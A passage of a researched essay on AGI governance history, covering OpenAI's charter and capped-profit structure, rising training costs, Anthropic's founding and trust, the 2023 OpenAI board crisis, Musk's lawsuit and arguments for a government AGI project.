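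In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader cuts its precautions because it fears a rival will overtake it. If the rival credibly promises not to try, the leader can take all the time it needs. OpenAI's promise therefore protects people as long as the leader believes it, even if OpenAI never has to keep it. Brockman had expressed the same idea when he wrote to Musk in January that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

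But almost all of these terms were open to interpretation, and OpenAI would be the one interpreting them. Suppose DeepMind had announced in 2019 that it had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2021. OpenAI could have answered that the chance was really 30%, or that a laboratory owned by Google was not value-aligned. The second answer would have come easily to OpenAI's founders, given what they had been writing about Hassabis. The promise was therefore more likely to apply to a project they already trusted than to the race they feared.

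It was also in tension with another commitment. OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. An organisation that must stay at the cutting edge will hire people who want to win, and later ask them to help another organisation win instead.

OpenAI repeated the promise for several years. In 2019 it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as one way its structure favoured a good outcome. Altman left it out of his April 2026 principles. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but collaborating does not require anyone to stop competing. Euronews (2026)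 described this as the end of the promise to step aside. It also quoted a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. In June 2026 the 2018 Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website.

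## 2018 to 2022: Rising costs and the move into companies

### Why universities and small nonprofits dropped out

In 2017, Sutskever warned Musk that university laboratories could no longer keep up with Google, and training costs have since borne him out. That same year, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about $900 of computing, according to an estimate in Stanford's 2024 AI Index. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. Buying the machines would have cost about $800 million. At its 2015 income of about $1 million a year, MIRI would have needed 40 years to pay for the training run and 800 years to buy the machines.

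The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A rival that learns which of the leader's experiments worked can skip much of this expense, so a small laboratory might still follow cheaply, but SIAI's plan had required it to build AGI first.

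Staff were expensive too. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, pay for researchers and engineers made up between 29% and 49% of the total cost. That pay included shares in the company, which a charity or university can't offer.

Universities had led the field until recently. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for computing power among models of the same period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s. The table shows their share a decade later and the most recent figures.

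| | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a leading model | $40 million (GPT-4, 2023) | $490 million (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Growth in training costs | 2.4 times a year (2016 to 2023) | 3.5 times a year (as of November 2026) |
| Models built by industry alone | 81% of large models (2022) | 92% of notable models (2025) |
| Models built by academia alone | About 10% of large models (early 2020s) | 1% of notable models (2025) |

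The latest costs come from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The latest shares come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. "Notable" includes some small models, so the two sets of shares are not strictly comparable, but universities have a very small share in both.

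Companies had begun to pull ahead well before 2018. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) found that firms' share of deep-learning papers at the main AI conferences had risen faster since 2012, mostly because of the largest technology companies. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reports Stuart Russell's explanation that once AI works well enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies invest more and the improvements continue. Russell thought industry had probably spent more on AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

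Besiroglu and colleagues also give reasons that have less to do with money. Running thousands of chips together takes dedicated engineers, whereas doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams. Many leading corporate laboratories belong to companies that rent out data centres, so they get machines cheaply. Academics also have wider interests, and they may see almost no value in a minor improvement on a well-explored task, even when it is worth a great deal to a company.

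Governments could still afford to train large models. Eight hundred million dollars is a modest sum for a large country, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that Chinese research organisations, some with generous state support, trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry. Rising costs therefore explain why safety thinkers gave up on small builders, but not why so many of them moved to companies instead of asking a government to fund a public laboratory.

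### Which institutions were trying

In 2017 Seth Baum, who had helped run the AGI-09 survey, tried to list every project in the world that was working towards AGI. He found 45, in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and few had any visible connection with a military. The three largest were DeepMind, which Google owned, OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and the Human Brain Project, a consortium of research institutes funded by the European Union. It was still possible to think that a company, a nonprofit or a public research programme could build AGI.

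Baum repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, more than before, partly because they searched more thoroughly. The projects had become more concentrated in private companies, and fewer published their code. More gave benefiting humanity as their goal, and fewer gave knowledge for its own sake.

These surveys are the best record of who was trying to build AGI but a poor guide to who might succeed. They count a professor with two students as one project and DeepMind as one project, so the number of projects could grow while the number with enough computers shrank. Baum also relied on public information, which would not reveal a secret military project.

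### OpenAI puts a ceiling on profits

OpenAI changed category between Baum's two surveys. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and attracting talented people, and that they knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

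OpenAI's first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit. Suppose an investor put in $10 million for a right to 1% of the company's profits. If the company eventually paid out $50 billion, the investor would keep the full 1%, or $500 million. If it paid out $500 billion, the 1% would come to $5 billion, of which the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. OpenAI expected to give later investors a lower multiple.

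The cap would therefore do nothing until OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in history. Until then, its investors had the same reasons as any others to want fast growth. The cap was insurance against AGI earning so much that its owners would end up with a large part of the economy. The profit-sharing promise that Bostrom had proposed in *Superintelligence* had a similar purpose.

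Readers of the technology forum Hacker News objected to the size of the multiple. Brockman answered that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company. One critic pointed out that Google's early investors had made only about 20 times their money, and asked how a company that hoped to do so much better could also say it didn't want to concentrate power. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that many of OpenAI's staff were worried too. The leadership wrote an FAQ for them, which included the question of whether they could trust OpenAI.

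Brockman's answer was consistent, since a cap of 100 times is low if the company might earn thousands of times what its investors put in. But the cap limited only how much money investors could take out. As the critic had noticed, whoever ran OpenAI would still control AGI after the investors had been paid, so oversight depended on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in 2025.

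### Why Anthropic's founders started another company

Dario Amodei, the biophysicist who debated MIRI's strategy in 2013, had become OpenAI's vice-president of research. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million. The founders registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of the directors.

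In 2023 Amodei told *Fortune* that while at OpenAI, the group had believed that more computing power would keep making models better but would not by itself give models good values. He said they trusted one another and wanted to work together. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left because of the deal with Microsoft. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

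Both interviews are recollections, and by 2024 Amodei had a reason to play down any earlier objection to commerce, because he ran a company that had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. But the interviews are consistent with what the founders did, since people who had left to escape commercial pressure would have been unlikely to start another company that needed investors.

Anthropic published its full argument in March 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*. Large models behave differently from small ones, and some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers who study small models could miss the most important problems. Some safety methods also work only with a capable model. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, which a weak model does badly. A safety laboratory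 therefore needs the strongest models. If it trains them itself, it needs a great deal of money, which laboratories usually raise by attracting investors and selling a product.

The founders also hoped to influence other companies and governments. If a leading company shows that customers will buy a carefully made model, its rivals may copy its precautions so as not to look worse. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A leading company can also tell governments from experience which rules are practical, which is harder for an outside critic.

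The weakest step in the first argument is the assumption that needing access to strong models means needing to build them. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Few of those researchers could have trained such a model themselves. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving outsiders controlled access to companies' systems and letting them audit those systems. Small models were also more useful than the argument implies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), one of Anthropic's first important papers on how language models work inside, studied models with no more than two layers.

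Anthropic could fairly reply that outside researchers have access only as long as a company allows it, and that the company may still refuse to show them how it trained a model or let them change the training. This is a good argument for having safety researchers inside at least one leading company. It is less clear that they needed to start a new company, since OpenAI and DeepMind already had safety teams.

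### Does another company speed up the race?

The obvious objection to Anthropic was that it gave OpenAI and DeepMind another rival. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if no team knows any team's capability, enmity is at its maximum and μ is 1. To bring the risk back to 50%, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all three teams by a third. Anthropic might have managed that by starting a race to the top, but its founders' recent departure from OpenAI made it harder.

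Anthropic replied that it would take care not to push the others forward. *Core Views* said that the company did not generally publish work that would make models more capable. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public only in 2023, when the gap between Claude and other released models was smaller. The delay is evidence of restraint, because in the meantime OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won a large lead in public attention that Anthropic might have had.

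The restraint was temporary. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the largest version beat competitors on most of the common tests. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Buying computing on this scale speeds up the race, even if the company publishes little.

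The remaining reply is that the race would have happened anyway, an argument Yudkowsky had abandoned in the early 2000s. This argument is weaker for Anthropic's founders than for most people, because Amodei had led the research at OpenAI that produced GPT-3, which persuaded many others to spend heavily on scale. His group had therefore helped create the race it later said it could not prevent. But nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, and they had plenty of reasons to compete with each other.

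### Grants, jobs and friendships

A less flattering explanation for the move into companies is that money, jobs and friendships led people there and the arguments came afterwards. The best-documented case is a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

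In 2013 Karnofsky wanted AI safety to become an academic field. In the 2017 announcement, Open Philanthropy instead looked for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, had advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought such organisations would be essential to safety research, especially if industry became more important relative to academia. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

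The grant was much larger than any other that Open Philanthropy had made in this area. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy wrote that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was predicting who would build AGI and planning to influence them, but it did not argue there that OpenAI *should* build it.

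Open Philanthropy's announcement ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fit, but did not say whether these two had taken part. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before it was published.

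These ties would worry any auditor because they put people with an interest in the decision in a position to influence it, but they don't show that those people changed it. Someone with no friends at OpenAI could have made the same forecast in 2017, and the forecast was right. The ties may have mattered more where there was less evidence, such as on whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted. Open Philanthropy described those leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", and it is hard to judge housemates impartially on that. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

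Many people took career advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people find jobs where they can do a lot of good. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy. In 2018 it published a guide to becoming a machine-learning engineer who works on safety, which told programmers that they could get such a job without a doctorate. Much of this work was at companies and at OpenAI. In October 2022 it published anonymous answers from people in the field about whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and the respondents disagreed sharply. In 2023 it reviewed work at leading AI laboratories and called it an important option, but warned that it could do substantial harm and that most people should avoid certain roles. In 2024 a critic on LessWrong asked it to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but it continued to list those in safety and security.

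So 80,000 Hours became more cautious just as the companies became richer and raised salaries. If money had been the main influence on its advice, one would expect the opposite. But its early encouragement had already sent people into the companies, and those people's friends then had a reason to think well of the companies.

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that readers kept asking him why the AI safety movement didn't oppose AI companies the way environmentalists oppose Exxon. He compared the AI field to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams, he wrote, and people worried about AI had helped to start all the leading companies.

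He answered that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to criticism. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the lead would pass to firms like Facebook, whose chief executive called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might be enough to solve alignment. His argument therefore depends on how long the campaign would delay superintelligence and how much worse the next builder would be, and he had no estimate of either.

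The rest of Alexander's case was about staying on good terms with the companies and AI researchers. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if those supporters opposed the companies. Companies might also agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results, or help to write regulations. Alexander was willing to accept a law that let only three big companies do AGI research, provided they did it slowly. He found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". Katja Grace answered his reasons later that year in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

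AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to his essay, suggests that shared beliefs mattered as well as parties. People who built AI and people who worried about it both hoped for a technological utopia and thought AI was the best way to create it. Similarly, an environmentalist who hoped that oil would one day save the world would probably get on better with Exxon.

Alexander knew the community well, but he was reporting his impression of it, and he was explaining why people did not fight the companies rather than who they wanted to build AGI. His evidence also fits both explanations, because access to the latest models is a good reason for a safety researcher to stay on friendly terms with a company and also a benefit the researcher would not want to lose.

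The two explanations can't be separated, because nobody recorded what people thought before and after they took a job or a grant, or compared them with similar people who took neither. People who already trusted companies were also more likely to apply to them, so a survey showing that employees approve of their employer would not prove that the salary changed their minds. Rising costs certainly had an effect of their own, because they ruled out building AGI at a small nonprofit for everybody, including those with no friends at OpenAI. Money and friendship more plausibly explain what happened next, when people had to choose between joining the companies, trying to restrain them from outside and asking governments to take over.

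### Whom AI researchers trusted

Most AI researchers were not part of this community. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked how much the researchers trusted various institutions to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest. The researchers trusted international bodies and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

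So the researchers put most trust in institutions that were not building large models, perhaps partly because an institution like the United Nations had never had the chance to misuse a powerful AI. The question was about AI in general, not who should build AGI, so a respondent could trust the European Union to regulate AI without wanting it to run a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues sent out the survey in autumn 2019, before GPT-3, and only about 17% of those they invited answered.

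The American public saw the military differently. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of the adults questioned had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, roughly the same share as for university researchers. A government project would have had more support among voters than among the people it would need to hire.

The closest later equivalent is a survey the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, although it covered fewer institutions and used different wording. Of just over 1,000 AI experts in the United States, 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies.

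## 2023 to 2026: Whether a company's charter can restrain it

In June 2023 an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked Sam Altman why anyone should trust him with so much power. He answered that nobody should trust any one person with it. He had no super-voting shares and did not want any. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." The board fired him that November and agreed within five days to take him back.

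Many safety thinkers who had accepted companies as the builders of AGI expected a company to raise the money and the charity that controlled it to step in if profit and safety conflicted. In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its nonprofit could "override any for-profit interests" and could cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it.

### What the board could do

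This was roughly right as a statement of law. The nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission set out in OpenAI's Charter. The directors chose their own successors, and a bare majority of them could dismiss the chief executive or a fellow director without investors' approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

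In November 2023 only six people held these powers, because three directors had left that year and the rest could not agree on replacements. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had once worked for Open Philanthropy. Removing Altman required the votes of all four directors other than him and Brockman.

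### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. On Saturday investors and executives pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety. By Sunday Altman was negotiating at the office, where he wore a guest badge. According to press reports, the board also asked Dario Amodei whether he would run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and he declined. That night it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and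 Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Most of those who had removed Altman were leaving as he returned (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and only D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

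The directors lost because almost everything that made OpenAI valuable could go somewhere else, even though no vote or court had gone against them. Employees were about to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft offered all the employees jobs. It already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, and Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

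This undermined the board's last threat, to let the company collapse. The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that a collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That is a reasonable belief for directors of such a charity, since a board that would never accept the loss of its company has no real veto. But by Monday, closing OpenAI would have sent most of its researchers to Microsoft, where they could have continued the work with the same technology and no charity in charge.

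Money was only part of the reason for the revolt. Many employees admired Altman, few knew the directors, and nobody had explained the decision to them. Some probably signed because everyone around them was signing. Still, a board that depends on its staff has to persuade them to accept decisions that may cost them a great deal of money.

### Whether the dismissal was about safety

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and reported its findings in March 2024. It found that the directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. The new board, which oversaw the review, published only a summary and restored Altman to the board the same day.

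Toner told a TED podcast that May that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he misled other directors to try to push her out. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied by pointing to the review. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year.

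The two accounts are mostly compatible. Directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about it, even when no particular model alarms them. But the crisis was an imperfect test of the case that mattered most to safety thinkers, in which a board stops a profitable system because it is dangerous. A board with an alarming test result to show might have kept more of the staff on its side, but it would also have been asking them to give up more.

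In March 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't work", and he called this a governance failure.

### The people who left in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

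Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April. He told Vox that he had joined hoping OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it, and he kept the shares.

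Kokotajlo's change of mind is easier to believe than most because he was prepared to lose money over it. But leaving OpenAI did not always mean giving up on AI companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. They had changed their minds about which company to work for, but we can't tell from the moves whether they thought a company *should* build AGI.

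### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The nonprofit would own shares and fund charitable work but give up control. In April 2025 a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to prevent this. Both officials had authority over OpenAI as a charity. In May, after talks with both officials, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

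OpenAI completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

The committee's power to delay a single product is easier to use than the directors' power in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive. Few people would resign over a delay, whereas the dismissal threatened everybody's job and shares. But the Foundation lost much of its claim on future profit. Under the old cap, it owned whatever profit was left once investors had received their maximum. Now it owns about a quarter of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.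 If AGI earned as much as OpenAI's founders once imagined, most of the money would go to other shareholders.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule them.

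### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI during its early years, and he wanted a court to rule that the founders had betrayed the charity. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. He first sued in March 2024, and he took the case to federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

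The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing OpenAI. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

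The case made many private emails public but did not settle what a charity may do with an AGI company. It also showed that promises about the distant future can be hard to enforce, because a donor who waits to see whether a charity will keep its word may miss the deadline to sue.

The two attorneys general obtained more than Musk did, even though only he went to trial. They had that influence because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity in 2015. That choice eventually restrained the company, but through public officials whom the founders had barely mentioned in their emails.

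### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders gave people with no financial interest in the company the power to elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold this power through a special class of stock, Class T. The number of directors they could elect was to rise in stages from one of five to two and then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

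The first five trustees included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and both had left by spring 2024. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four had made a career in AI alignment. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

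Anthropic had promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board by 2027. The trust gained that majority in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director on a board of seven. In May one of the trust's other three directors resigned. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise and answered "Kinda". The seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). For more than four months, then, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break any tie.

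It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety commitments, complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A large enough supermajority could do this without the trustees' consent, but outsiders did not know the threshold. His post passes on the reassuring fact that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so could not count towards the supermajority. Two years later, loops found no provision for this power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

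Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its sale of shares to the public, sets out a more elaborate arrangement.

| Class of stock | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose |
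| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Class F shares disappear after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If the founders cannot agree on how to vote these shares, the votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

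This protects Anthropic from outside investors much better than OpenAI's structure did in 2023, but it gives less protection from the founders and staff. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's chief executive and staff had no legal right to overrule the board when they did so, but the equivalent groups at Anthropic would have that right. People who trust Anthropic's employees to defend its mission may like this, but those employees have a lot of money at stake. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from the week of the filing, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 17 times what OpenAI was worth when its staff revolted.

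Outsiders have not seen Anthropic's trust tested in a serious conflict. The trustees have appointed directors and chosen new trustees, but there is no public record of them removing a director or blocking something the founders wanted. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. To stop a dangerous project against Dario Amodei's wishes, they would need directors willing to overrule or dismiss him. Researchers could then leave for rivals eager to hire them, the same problem OpenAI's board faced.

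### What safety thinkers concluded

Some people blamed the directors more than the company's structure. Shear, who had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, wrote when he took over OpenAI that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that the process and communications had been "handled very badly". Mowshowitz argued within days that the directors had real grievances but hurt themselves badly by refusing to explain them. Both criticisms are fair, and a better-prepared board might have won. But it would have had to prepare in secret and then win over hundreds of employees in a weekend, which would be hard for part-time directors.

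Others wanted stronger law. *Not For Private Gain* argued that a charity's control was worth defending and asked public officials to enforce it. Stein-Perlman and loops asked only that Anthropic publish the documents that would show what its trust can do. Christiano has now served under both companies' arrangements. He presumably thinks such seats are worth filling, though he may not think they are enough.

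The clearest change of mind came from Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who lost the fight with Altman. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they recalled joining the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's way of governing itself could be a model for others. They now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their account of their earlier optimism is a recollection, but their taking unpaid board seats supports it. Their recent defeat also gave them a personal reason to think badly of the arrangement.

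In early June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, wrote about the companies' financial incentives: "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". They asked for the freedom to warn the public without losing their shares. Toner and McCauley asked for government regulation, but neither group proposed that someone else build AGI.

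Within weeks of the crisis at OpenAI, Alex Leader, a strategy consultant from outside the safety field, called on democratic governments to lead the development of AGI themselves. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) proposed a national agency to do it. He took the dispute at OpenAI as evidence of what goes wrong when private organisations are in charge. It is good evidence of that, but he also needed evidence that a government agency would control its leaders better, and the dispute provided none.

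## 2024 to 2026: Arguments over a single national project

### Aschenbrenner's case for government

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew much the same lesson from OpenAI's crisis as Leader had, and far more people read him. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when the company fired him for allegedly leaking information, an allegation he disputed. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. In its fourth part, *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that this was the only sane option.

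Aschenbrenner's most urgent worry was theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. He thought no private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies once stealing them became China's top priority. Protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, rooms built for secret work and guarded data centres. He thought this alone almost settled the case for a national project, because an American company's precautions are useless if somebody less careful is running a stolen copy.

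Securing the model weights would also protect the American lead over China, and Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of that lead as time for safety work. Competing companies would find it hard to take that time, which is why Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had recommended merging teams. But Aschenbrenner's merger would leave out China, the rival he feared most.

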